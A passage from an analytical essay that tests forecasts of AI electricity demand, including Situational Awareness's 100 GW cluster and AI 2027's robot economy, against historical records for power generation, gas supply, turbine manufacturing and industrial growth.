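We can extend Dean's path with his own assumptions. Chips grow 25 per cent a year in total area. Computing per unit of area grows 35 per cent a year, while computing per watt grows 26 per cent, so each unit of area needs about 7 per cent more power. Together, these make the yearly power addition grow by 34 per cent:

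- 2028: 33 × 1.34 = 44 GW
- 2029: 44 × 1.34 = 59 GW
- 2030: 59 × 1.34 = 79 GW

The total at the end of 2030 would be about 245 GW, even if companies retired no chips. A more realistic allowance for overhead would raise this, but reaching the 435 GW estimate would also require growth that Dean's published assumptions do not include.

The AI Futures Project appears to have lowered its estimate. An earlier version of Europe 2031's forecast gives the project's most recent figure as 300 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 extended this by one year with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears a limit, and got 373 GW in 2031. The current version rounds this to 370 GW and explains the slowdown. AI power once grew 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold, and the forecast is for only 1.25-fold growth in 2031.

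Annual additions can keep growing while percentage growth slows. A logistic curve through 30 GW at the end of 2025, 300 GW in 2030 and 373 GW in 2031 adds 23 GW in 2026 and about 80 GW in 2030, its steepest year. The 2030 addition is about half the record one-year increase in world electricity output.

The earlier version attributed the 300 GW estimate to a forthcoming AI Futures Project scenario called AI 2030. The scenario that the project released in July 2026 is instead called *AI 2040*, and it is introduced as a recommendation (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. One of the scenario's supplements deals with computing, but power demand under an international agreement to slow AI is a different quantity from the 435 GW or 300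 GW that unrestricted growth might require.

### Can the chip industry make that many chips?

Europe 2031 checks its total against the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It assumes that about 700 machines will exist by 2031, building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. Between 2026 and 2031, these machines could in theory produce AI chips needing 780 to 870 GW. Phones, computers and other products also need advanced chips, so Europe 2031 considers a case in which AI gets half of the machines' capacity. The result is 390 to 430 GW, slightly above its forecast.

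The comparison leaves out replacement chips, so the margin is smaller than it looks. Dean assumes that AI chips last about four years, which means companies would have to replace everything installed by the end of 2027 before the end of 2031. On the logistic curve, manufacturers would make about 60 GW of chips in 2026 and 2027, followed by the 373 GW still in use in 2031. The total of about 430 GW would take all of the capacity that Europe 2031 allows for AI. Companies might keep their older chips longer, as many do now, which would reduce the need for replacements.

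The 435 GW estimate would be harder to meet because it requires more than 400 GW of new chips by 2030, a year earlier. AI would probably need more than half of the machines' output. This is still possible in principle, since the theoretical maximum is about twice as high. Packaging and memory could stop the industry from reaching either total.

### Where the chips go

The ceiling on chip production is global, but power plants must be near, or at least connected to, the data centres they serve. So the precedent ratio for the longer forecasts depends more on how much of the world total is in the United States than on which world total is right.

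The AI Futures Project's estimates, as described in the earlier version of Europe 2031, put 87 per cent of the world's AI computing in the United States in 2026 and 11 per cent in China. By the end of the decade, the shares are 84 per cent and 16 per cent, which leaves nothing for other countries. Europe 2031 disagrees with this part of the forecast and puts Europe's current share at about 5 per cent. Based on a list of existing and announced sites, it expects Europe's capacity to grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. Announced gigawatt-scale projects in the Gulf states, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total another 24 GW.

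Companies may cancel some of those projects, and others may not be public yet, but a forecast with no AI data centres outside the United States and China is clearly wrong. Europe 2031 puts just under 70 per cent in the United States, 15 per cent in China, 11 per cent in the rest of the world and the remainder in Europe.

The unit also affects each country's share. China accounts for about 11.5 per cent of the world's AI power demand but only about 5 per cent of its AI computing, because Chinese chips are less efficient. Calculating shares of power demand from H100-equivalents would therefore overstate the United States' share.

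The starting point for the longer forecasts in the table is the end of 2025, when the chips sold worldwide needed 30 GW. The table assumes that about 20 GW of that was in the United States, and that the American share of the 435 GW estimate is between 70 and 84 per cent.

| Forecast | Territory | AI power at the end | Average addition, GW per year | Precedent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025, for 2030 | World | 435 GW | 81 | 0.5 |
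| AI Futures Project, 2025, for 2030 | United States | 305–365 GW | 57–69 | 2.8–3.5 |
| AI Futures Project, later estimate for 2030 | World | 300 GW | 54 | 0.3 |
| AI Futures Project, later estimate for 2030 | United States | 252 GW | 46 | 2.3 |
| Europe 2031, for 2031 | World | 373 GW | 57 | 0.3 |
| Europe 2031, for 2031 | United States | 255 GW | 39 | 2.0 |
| Europe 2031, for 2031 | China | 56 GW | 9 | 0.1 |

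In all three forecasts, the average yearly rise in demand is within the record annual rise in world electricity output. If demand grew by the same percentage each year, however, it would rise by 180 GW in 2030 under the 435 GW estimate, slightly more than the record. China could meet its part of Europe 2031's forecast with a tenth of its own record annual rise in output. In some years, its output has risen by more than the 57 GW a year that Europe 2031 forecasts for the entire world.

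Each of these forecasts would require US electricity generation to rise by at least twice the record annual increase every year for five or six years, if the data centres ran at full load. At that load, the 255 GW in Europe 2031 would use half as much electricity as the country generated in 2025. At 60 to 80 per cent load, the required annual rise would be 1.2 to 1.6 times the record for Europe 2031 and 1.7 to 2.8 times the record for the 435 GW estimate.

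The forecasts exceed the record for construction, set during the gas boom, by less than they exceed the record for growth in consumption. From 2000 to 2005, in its fastest sustained build-out, the United States added 33 GW of capacity a year, which could have supplied 30 GW of steady output if the plants had run nearly all the time. Even if every new plant served AI, Europe 2031's forecast would require 1.3 times that rate for six years, and the 435 GW estimate about twice that rate for five.

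Moving data centres abroad would help only a little. Europe 2031 also describes a future in which Europe triples its share to 15 per cent by 2031, mostly by taking share from the United States. The American share would fall by about nine percentage points, which would lower the precedent ratio from 2.0 to 1.7.

### Lower forecasts for the same years

Most other forecasters expect far less. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power* (2025) suggests that computing could require 200 GW worldwide by 2030, half of it in the United States. Gartner forecasts 290 GW for all data centres in 2030, slightly less than the AI Futures Project's lower estimate for AI alone. BloombergNEF expects all American data centres to have 194 GW in 2035, about 60 GW less than Europe 2031 forecasts for American AI four years earlier.

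The IEA's November 2026 forecast is lower still. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the agency counts 93 large "AI factories", or data centres built specifically for AI, with a total projected capacity of around 50 GW, or about 540 MW each on average. Europe 2031's forecast would require about 640 more sites of that size by the end of 2031.

A count of identified sites will tend to miss demand several years away, because developers have not yet chosen many of the locations. IEA satellite tracking also shows that the capacity of AI factories more than tripled in 18 months. That is faster than doubling each year, the rate that would take AI past Dean's 62 GW in 2027.

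Forecasts that start from construction plans have been rising towards those that start from chips. According to Tom's Hardware, BloombergNEF's December 2025 projection of 106 GW for American data centres in 2035 was 36 per cent above its April projection. Seven months later, the firm raised it by another 83 per cent, to 194 GW.

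## Situational Awareness: the 100-gigawatt cluster and total AI demand in 2030

The training cluster in *Situational Awareness* would have to grow by 45 GW a year after 2028 to reach 100 GW in 2030. That is more than twice the largest yearly rise in American electricity output. Aschenbrenner's forecast for total AI demand would be much harder to supply, because it rises by about 390 GW in the same two years, more than world electricity output has grown in any two years.

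Both power figures would be closer to precedent if Aschenbrenner assumed less than 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The cluster's figure would also be closer if its budget stayed at a trillion dollars.

### The cluster's last two years

Aschenbrenner's cluster grows tenfold every two years, so 90% of its 2030 capacity is added after 2028. It grows from 1 GW in 2026 to 10 GW in 2028, an average of 4.5 GW a year, which is less than a quarter of the American output record. It then grows by 90 GW between 2028 and 2030. At a constant percentage rate, it would reach about 32 GW in 2029 and add about 68 GW in the final year.

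| Record for the United States | GW per year | Ratio for 45 GW (average) | Ratio for 68 GW (last year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential output of the gas plants added in 2002 | 52 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Rise in output, 2010 (rebound) | 20 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Rise in output, 1988 (best year without a rebound) | 15 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The gas boom is the only American precedent on this scale. Supplying a steady 45 GW takes about 50 GW of gas plants running at 90 per cent of capacity, slightly less than developers opened in 2002. Developers would have to match that year's total two years in a row and sell all the power to one customer. At an average load of 60 to 80 per cent, the ratio to the 2010 record would fall to between 1.4 and 1.8.

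The world's largest power station, China's Three Gorges Dam, has 22.5 GW of capacity and averaged about 13 GW in 2020, its best year. The 100 GW cluster would use nearly eight times that average. China began building the dam in 1994 and started the last of its main turbines in 2012, whereas Aschenbrenner's schedule requires adding the output of three and a half such dams every year.

Aschenbrenner calls distributed training a key uncertainty and writes that the task would be a lot easier if developers could spread the cluster over 100 locations instead of one. Each location would need 1 GW, about as much as the largest AI data centre uses today, and could draw on a different part of the grid. This would solve the problem of finding a site, but the country would still have to supply another 45 GW each year, and developers would have to open a new gigawatt site about every eight days for two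 years.

Aschenbrenner also wonders when technology companies will start buying aluminium smelters for their power contracts. His example, the Alouette smelter in Quebec, draws up to 930 MW, which is nearly enough for the 2026 cluster but less than 1 per cent of what the 2030 cluster would need.

### How fast the largest data centres are growing

Epoch AI tracks the record for the largest AI data centre, measured by the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling. Google's site in Papillion held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW. By June 2026 the record had quadrupled to 946 MW, at Colossus 2. It grew about 2.3-fold a year, or doubled every ten months, while Aschenbrenner projects that the largest cluster will grow 3.2-fold a year.

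The *Situational Awareness* forecast for 2026 was still accurate. *Situational Awareness* counts from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, so its cluster reaches 1 GW in August 2026. Colossus 2 already needed 1.1 to 1.3 GW in June, including cooling. Slower growth had not yet made the forecast too high because the largest data centres started well ahead of it. Papillion's 237 MW was more than twice the 100 MW forecast for 2024.

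Colossus 2's chips also do not all work on one model, as a training cluster's would, because its owner shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

The plans for 2028 are much smaller than the forecast. Epoch AI has identified three sites that would set new records that year:

- Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 1.7 GW in January
- Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, with 1.9 GW in March
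- Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW in May

Each has about half the power that the ten-month doubling would predict. Including cooling, Fairwater would need roughly 3 GW, less than a third of Aschenbrenner's 10 GW. A single site that size would have to grow more than 30-fold by August 2030 to catch up with his path.

The table extends both rates to 2030 and adds 20 to 40 per cent to Epoch AI's figures to cover cooling and losses. The last row starts from the planned Fairwater site and uses the slower growth rate, about 1.5-fold a year, that Epoch AI found when it fitted a separate trend to the planned sites.

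| Largest cluster or site, GW of facility power | Mid-2026 | August 2028 | August 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Record keeps doubling every ten months | 1.1–1.3 | 7–8 | 37–43 |
| Planned sites, then slower growth | 1.1–1.3 | about 3 | 7–8 |

Even if the record kept doubling every ten months, the largest site would have less than half of the 100 GW.

Epoch AI warns against relying much on either trend. The faster one comes from only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by exceeding its own earlier size. Each power estimate could easily be off by a factor of 1.4, and each date by six months. When Epoch AI varied the data within those errors, estimated growth ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year, and at the slower rates the planned sites are consistent with past growth. Its data also cover mainly the United States, so a larger site elsewhere may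 be missing. Still, Epoch AI thinks it has found most of the record-holders through 2028, and a company that wanted 10 GW at one site by then would probably have started building already.

SoftBank has announced a site of about that size, an AI complex in Ohio that could draw 10 GW, with gas plants to be installed by the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026). The gas plants would have 9.2 GW of capacity, enough to make them the biggest power plant in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Trump-Backed Gas Plant Could Become Biggest US Power Polluter* (2026). The developers hope to open the first phase, which is only 800 MW, in 2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank’s 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure*. By August 2026 the project had shrunk to 8 GW, according to Data Center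 Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. If SoftBank finishes on time, it will have a cluster roughly the size of the one Aschenbrenner projected for 2028, two years later than he projected.

A developer could still assemble 10 GW in 2028 by linking sites. Hyperion, New Carlisle, Fairwater and an enlarged Colossus 2 would together have 7.4 GW of computing equipment, or 9 to 10 GW with cooling, but they belong to four different companies. On current plans, even the 2028 cluster would need something like the national consortium that Aschenbrenner suggests might be needed for the trillion-dollar cluster.

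### All AI at 100 per cent of American electricity production

In a second table, Aschenbrenner projects that all AI will need power equivalent to 5 per cent of American electricity production in 2026 (24 GW), 20 per cent in 2028 (97 GW) and 100 per cent in 2030 (485 GW).

Total AI demand grows by 36 GW a year from 2026 to 2028, which is 1.8 times the American record but only a fifth of the world record. From 2028 to 2030, it grows by 388 GW, or 194 GW a year. If demand grew by the same percentage in 2029 and 2030, it would rise by 268 GW in 2030 alone.

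| Record | GW per year | Ratio for 194 GW (average) | Ratio for 268 GW (last year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, rise in output, 2010 | 20 | 9.7 | 13 |
| China, rise in output, 2021 | 86 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| China, potential output of all plants added in 2025 | 120 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| World, rise in output, 2024 (best year without a rebound) | 134 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| World, rise in output, 2021 (rebound) | 170 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

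Other forecasters assume that 50 to 83 per cent of AI power demand would be in the United States. If the same shares applied here, the country would need 97 to 161 GW more each year, five to eight times its record annual increase.

Worldwide, the forecast slightly exceeds precedent. If the data centres ran at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, the average ratio would fall to between 0.7 and 0.9. AI would then take most of a record increase in world electricity output two years in a row, leaving the rest for factories, homes and electric cars.

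The forecast may be larger still, because Aschenbrenner seems to have counted only the power for each year's new chips, not for those already installed. He expected manufacturers to ship 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents in 2024. At 1 kW each, these would need 5 to 10 GW, which matches the 1 to 2 per cent of American production in his table. The 100 million he expected for 2028 would need 100 GW, which matches his 20 per cent. If the 2030 figure also covers only new chips, AI would add 485 GW of demand in that year, nearly three times the world record.

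But he presents the figures as AI's total demand, and his spending forecast fits that reading better. He forecasts that AI investment will double every year to reach $8 trillion in 2030, which implies $4 trillion in 2029. At the $30 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for current data centres, the $12 trillion spent in those two years would buy 400 GW, close to the 388 GW increase.

Spending on that scale would have few precedents. Eight trillion dollars was more than a quarter of American GDP when Aschenbrenner wrote. He compares AI investment with the British railway boom of the 1840s, when private investment over a decade came to about 40 per cent of a year's GDP. For the United States, he converts this to $11 trillion over ten years, or $1.1 trillion a year. The comparison supports his forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 much better than his forecast of $8 trillion for 2030. In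 a footnote, he writes that spending more than $10 trillion a year could become plausible later if AGI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Chips would be another obstacle. He estimates that AI in 2030 would need four times the advanced chip-making capacity that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI processors, had in 2024. TSMC had taken about five years to double in size, and he thinks it would have to expand at least twice as fast.

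Total AI power demand has so far grown faster than Situational Awareness forecast. The chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW, more than the 24 GW it forecast for 2026. To reach its figure of 485 GW at the end of 2030, demand would have to grow by 75 per cent a year, which is slower than its recent yearly doubling. Demand would rise by an average of 91 GW a year over those five years, about half the world record for annual additions, but by about 207 GW in the last year. The AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate for 2030 is 435 GW, only a tenth below the Situational Awareness figure.

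Total AI power demand has exceeded Aschenbrenner's forecast, but the largest site is falling behind it because companies have spread their chips over many data centres. In his figures, the largest cluster's share of all AI power rises from 4 per cent in 2026 to 21 per cent in 2030. The largest data centre at the end of 2025 accounted for a little under 3 per cent. A company could plausibly control a fifth of the world's AI chips in 2030, but it would have them at dozens of sites.

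### Enough gas for the cluster, but not for all AI

Aschenbrenner proposes to power the 100 GW cluster with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shales around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day when he wrote. He estimates that this gas could generate just under 150 GW continuously in simple generators, or 250 GW in combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine.

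He writes that the cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, each producing 0.01 billion cubic feet a day. His other figures imply somewhat more:

- gas for 100 GW in combined-cycle plants = 36 × 100 ÷ 250 = 14 billion cubic feet a day, or about 1,400 wells
- gas for 100 GW in simple generators = 36 × 100 ÷ 150 = 24 billion cubic feet a day, or 2,400 wells

The 1,200 wells would be enough only if power plants turned about two-thirds of the gas's energy into electricity, which is more than the best plants achieve. *The Misguided Stampede to Build Gas Power Plants* (2026), by IEEFA, a research group that opposes most new gas plants, gives the fuel use of Dominion's Greensville plant in Virginia, one of the most efficient in the country. At Greensville's rate, 100 GW would burn about 15 billion cubic feet of gas a day, which supports the higher numbers.

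The difference hardly affects his argument. He assumes that one rig drills three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill 1,200 wells in ten months, or the larger number his other figures imply in 12 to 20 months. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs as recently as 2019, twice as many as when he wrote, so the region has already handled the extra drilling he proposes.

He makes a larger error in estimating that two new wells a month, which would occupy a single rig, would be enough to replace wells as they run dry. Each well yields about 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime, which the cluster would burn in 20 to 33 hours. The cluster would therefore need 22 to 37 new wells a month, or 7 to 12 rigs. Two wells a month would sustain a cluster of about 10 GW. Even the corrected number of rigs is small for a region that once had 80.

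The yearly growth in gas supply would have to be close to the record. An extra 90 GW between 2028 and 2030 would raise daily gas demand by 6 to 11 billion cubic feet each year. American production rose by about 10 billion cubic feet a day in 2018, at the height of the shale boom. That increase was spread across many buyers, and new export terminals for liquefied gas now compete for the supply.

Moving the gas would be harder than producing it. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries gas from the same shales to Virginia, can deliver about 2 billion cubic feet a day, so the cluster would need the equivalent of 7 to 12 such pipelines. The project opened in 2024, years late, and IEEFA puts its cost at about $9.7 billion, $6.2 billion over the original estimate. Building the cluster near the wells would avoid most of the difficulty, but Aschenbrenner's other remedy, spreading the cluster over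 100 sites, could add to it.

The price of gas would matter less. EIA expected it to average $4.40 per million British thermal units in 2027, and IEEFA calculates that Greensville's fuel would then cost $38.50 per megawatt-hour. At that rate the cluster's fuel would cost about $34 billion a year, roughly 1 per cent of the $3 trillion it would cost to build 100 GW of data centres at current prices.

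This does not extend to all AI, because generating 485 GW from gas would take 70 to 116 billion cubic feet a day. The United States produces a little over 100 billion, so it would need to expand output by at least two-thirds and possibly double it. Aschenbrenner points out that American shale gas production more than doubled in a decade, and that doubling it again could supply almost four 100 GW clusters. However, the total AI demand in his table for 2030 is equivalent to nearly five.

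### Building the gas plants

Aschenbrenner recognised that generators would be harder to obtain than gas. He estimated that 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion, or just under $1,000 per kilowatt, and that developers could build combined-cycle plants in about two years.

The cost was at the low end of the range even in 2024 and has since more than doubled. The average American combined-cycle project cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025, up from less than $1,500 in 2023, according to BloombergNEF figures in Saul's *Cost to Build a Natural Gas-Fired Power Plant Surges 66%, BNEF Says* (2026). Developers planning plants for after 2028 have received quotes of $2,400 to $2,600, according to Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026). IEEFA puts the newest proposals at $2,500 or more, though it relies partly on an earlier Lazard report. SoftBank's Ohio plants would cost about $3,600 per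 kilowatt if the $33 billion budget covers only the 9.2 GW of generation.

The table uses 111 GW of plants for a steady 100 GW, a margin that Aschenbrenner did not allow.

| Estimate | Dollars per kilowatt | Plants for the 100 GW cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | under 1,000 | about $100 billion (for 100 GW) |
| BloombergNEF, average for 2025 | 2,157 | $240 billion |
| Lazard, quotes for plants after 2028 | 2,400–2,600 | $270–290 billion |
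| SoftBank's plants in Ohio | about 3,600 | $400 billion |

In *Resource Cost (RECOST) Model Updated for Q3 2026* (2026), the consulting firm E3 sees no sign that these costs will ease before 2030. But the increase would probably not stop anyone who could afford the chips, because at $2,500 per kilowatt, power plants would add about $2.8 billion to each gigawatt of data centre, which already costs around $30 billion.

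Delivery times are a more serious problem. Two years may still be a fair estimate for construction, but developers now wait much longer for the turbines. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, the largest American manufacturer, was taking reservations in July 2026 for delivery in 2031. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that turbines take six years to arrive. The research group GridLab (2025) found in September 2025 that new combined-cycle plants often could not open before 2030 or 2031. A developer who decided today to build the cluster's power plants could not start construction until after the 2030 date, unless it could buy turbines that someone else had ordered.

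GE Vernova (2026) reports that its turbine orders and reservations rose from 116 GW in June 2026 to 122 GW in September, and it expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year. The company can make about 20 GW of turbines a year and aims for 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive gas demand — and help a turbine-maker*. Even at 30 GW a year, it would need more than four years to build 130 GW.

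Other manufacturers are in a similar position. Energy Central puts the industry's worldwide capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year, compared with orders of 110 GW in 2025. According to *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026), expansion plans could raise production by about 30 per cent by 2030, to around 80 to 90 GW a year.

The cluster alone would need 50 GW of new gas plants a year from 2028 to 2030. If these were combined-cycle plants, which get about a third of their power from a steam turbine, they would need about 33 GW of gas turbines a year, or half of what the world's factories can make now. Simple-cycle plants would open sooner, and Luckow finds that developers increasingly choose them for that reason, but these plants would need the full 50 GW of gas turbines a year and burn far more gas.

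Developers have already ordered gas turbines for a good part of the 100 GW the cluster would need, though for other customers. American orders reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, when they totalled 66 GW, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Another 18 GW followed in the first quarter of 2026. S&P Global's analysts expect roughly 80 GW of new American gas plants through 2030. If all of them served the cluster and ran at 90 per cent of capacity, they would supply 72 GW.

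Aschenbrenner's plan would have needed only 18 or 19 GW of new gas plants a year if spread over the six years from 2024 to 2030, which is well below the pace of the early 2000s. But few developers ordered turbines that early. According to EIA, developers planned to add only 6.3 GW of gas capacity in 2026, about half of it combined-cycle.

He also wrote that the barriers to building in America were "entirely self-made", meaning climate commitments, permitting and regulation. Permits and grid connections still delay projects, and Luckow lists both among the risks to new gas plants. But in 2026, even developers who are willing and permitted to burn gas must wait for turbines. Wood Mackenzie attributes the turbine shortage partly to a lack of specialised workers and components, which deregulation would not quickly fix.

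The shortfall for all AI is several times larger. Adding 194 GW of steady output a year would require about 216 GW of new gas plants a year, nearly four times the American record for new capacity. Even if all the plants were combined-cycle, they would need about 144 GW of gas turbines a year, around twice what the industry can now make.

Solar farms do not need turbines, and IEEFA notes that developers can build them in 18 to 36 months. Aschenbrenner thought solar power with batteries would be harder than using gas. At a typical American capacity factor of 24 per cent, the cluster's final 90 GW would require installing 375 GW of panels in two years, plus batteries to run it at night. That is about 188 GW a year, six times the most that American developers have added in a year, though China installed 315 GW in 2025.

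## Robot economies that double within a year or so

A robot economy that started with 1 per cent of the world's electricity and doubled its use every year would need a larger increase in supply in its fourth year than the world has ever recorded in one year. During its seventh year, its use would reach the world's current total. *AI 2027* describes growth at about this speed from the end of 2028, and several researchers argue that such growth is possible with existing production methods once machines can do all human work.

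### What AI 2027 describes after 2027

In the ending of AI 2027 where AI companies keep racing, the United States and China create special economic zones in 2028, where governments waive most regulation and AI plans factory construction. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million new robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that an economy like this would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and sooner if it could buy from the existing economy. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and it starts to cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.

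The slowdown ending has a similar build-up. The leading company starts buying car factories in early 2028. Converting a tenth of American car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. The company expects output of all kinds of robots, including vehicles and assembly equipment, to reach a million a month by mid-2028.

Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. Humanoid output was doubling every six months. At that pace, it would pass 12 million a year in 2030, more than a year later than in *AI 2027*.

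Neither ending gives a figure for the robot economy's power demand. The notes mention only that factories would make solar panels before they were needed and that fusion might also supply energy.

We can estimate a minimum for the added power demand from the robots alone. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) that a robot draws about 1 kW and does the work of four people. On Binder's figures, each robot also needs about 0.4 kW of data-centre power for computing. Twelve million new robots a year would therefore add about 16 GW of demand, a fifth of China's record rise in output. The factories, mines and smelters that supply the robots would add more, but the scenario does not describe them in enough detail to estimate how much.

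### Doubling from 35 GW

World electricity output averages about 3,500 GW, so 1 per cent is 35 GW. This is slightly more than the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025, and about what two years of robot production at *AI 2027*'s rate would use. The table compares the growth of a robot economy, assumed to use 35 GW at the end of 2028, with the record rises in electricity output of 86 GW in China and 170 GW worldwide.

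| Electricity use doubles every | Yearly addition passes China's record | Yearly addition passes the world record | Use equals today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Year 3 (2031) | Year 4 (2032) | After 6.6 years (2035) |
| 2 years | Year 7 (2035) | Year 9 (2037) | After 13.3 years (2042) |
| 4 years | Year 16 (2044) | Year 20 (2048) | After 26.6 years (2055) |

In the middle row, electricity use doubles every two years. This happens if output also doubles every two years, or if output doubles every year but energy use grows half as fast, so that each doubling of output raises energy use by about 41 per cent. In the last row, output doubles every two years and energy use again grows half as fast.

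If the robot economy doubles every year, it adds 140 GW of demand in its third year and 280 GW in its fourth, which is 1.6 times the world record. Supplying that 280 GW from solar farms at a 20 per cent capacity factor would take 1,400 GW of panels in one year, more than four times what China installed in 2025. In the seventh year, the robot economy adds 2,240 GW, 13 times the world record.

The starting size matters less than the doubling time. If the robot economy began with 3.5 GW instead of 35 GW and doubled every year, it would reach 35 GW in a little over three years.

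No country has sustained growth close to the rates in the first two rows. South Korea's generation doubled every 5.7 years between 1970 and 1990, and China's every 6.1 years between 2000 and 2010. Doubling every year would be nearly six times as fast as South Korea's growth, while doubling every four years would be only 1.4 times as fast. The closest precedent is AI, whose power demand roughly tripled in 2025. But AI companies bought their chips, buildings and electricity from an economy more than a hundred times larger. A robot economy could also buy what it needed from a larger economy at first, but not once it made up much of the world's industry.

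Yearly doubling is also too slow for the end of *AI 2027*. It would raise the robot economy's power use from 35 GW at the end of 2028 to about 80 GW in early 2030, which is roughly 2 per cent of the world's present electricity output and surely far less than an economy spread across the ocean would use. To match present world output by then, the robot economy would have to double about every two months. The AI Futures Project does expect growth to speed up, by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 30-fold, over the whole story. The economy now doubles every 20 years, so a 30-fold speed-up would make it double about every eight months. At that rate, the robot economy would need more than a quarter of the world's electricity at the end of 2028, instead of 1 per cent, to match present output by early 2030.

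### The case for yearly doubling

The AI Futures Project supports its estimate with a calculation about car factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 750,000 cars a year, together weighing around 1.5 million tonnes. The building probably weighs well under a million tonnes, judging by its floor area and the weight of the Empire State Building, so the plant makes more than its own weight in cars each year. By this reasoning, a robotic economy might reproduce itself about as quickly.

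The comparison leaves out most of what it takes to make a car. Steelworks, mines, chip factories and power stations also have to grow, and many need far more equipment per dollar of output than a car plant does.

Binder includes these industries by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. *Part 1* combines the 2017 tables with data on the buildings and machines each industry owns, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots and AI did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. For an economy with a single product, the calculation would be:

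- growth rate = (yearly output − materials used up − wear and tear) ÷ value of buildings and machines
- doubling time = 0.693 ÷ growth rate

The calculation finds the mix of 398 industries that can grow fastest, with all of them growing at the same rate and none running short of inputs. That rate is called the Von Neumann growth rate. The mix has much more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy, and far fewer consumer goods and services.

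| Assumptions in *Part 1* | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants used as much as today | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Cost of robots and computing included | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Plants also run at emergency levels | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and construction delays added | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Part of output consumed instead of reinvested | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

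Robots affect the result only modestly because they would be cheap compared with the labour they replace. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes a robot costs $30,000 and does work that would otherwise cost about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Binder adds that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly slow growth. In *Part 1*, however, a tenfold increase in cost lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to just over two if plants are used as much as they are today.

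None of this requires new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder allows producers to change their methods, for example by building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner or by using the cheapest production method from any year since 1947. The central estimate of the doubling time then falls to four to eight months. According to *Part 1*, other researchers who assume full automation have also estimated a doubling time of about a year. They include Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The AI Futures Project says it broadly agrees with Forethought's account of an industrial explosion.

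### Electricity would grow more slowly at first

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* starts from today's American economy and finds that machinery and metals could double within months, while electricity would take years. Machinery is a small industry, so redirecting a little spending can expand it quickly. Power generation would take longer because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output.

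If plants ran at emergency levels and new equipment worked as soon as someone paid for it, the output of utilities would double in 2.4 years. A more realistic case in *Part 2* has an average delay of half a year and reinvests half of all output. The first doubling then takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Utilities include gas and water as well as electricity, but if electricity grew at the same pace, the United States would have to add:

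- first doubling: 506 GW ÷ 4.3 years = 118 GW a year, or 5.9 times the American record
- second doubling: 1,012 GW ÷ 2.3 years = 440 GW a year, or 22 times the American record

The first doubling equals growth of 17 per cent a year, which is not far above South Korea's 13 per cent but starts from a far larger base. The second doubling would exceed both the national growth rates and the world record in gigawatts.

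These results depend heavily on the assumed delay of six months. Binder counts the average delay as half the construction time, because money is spent gradually over the course of a project. Solar farms now take 18 to 36 months to build, which would make the delay 9 to 18 months. With a delay of one year, the first doubling takes 5.8 years, almost the same as South Korea's average. That would still add 87 GW a year, slightly more than China's record. Binder expects robots that work around the clock to build faster than people do. This is plausible for a solar farm, but it would not shorten the current wait for gas turbines until the turbine factories had expanded too.

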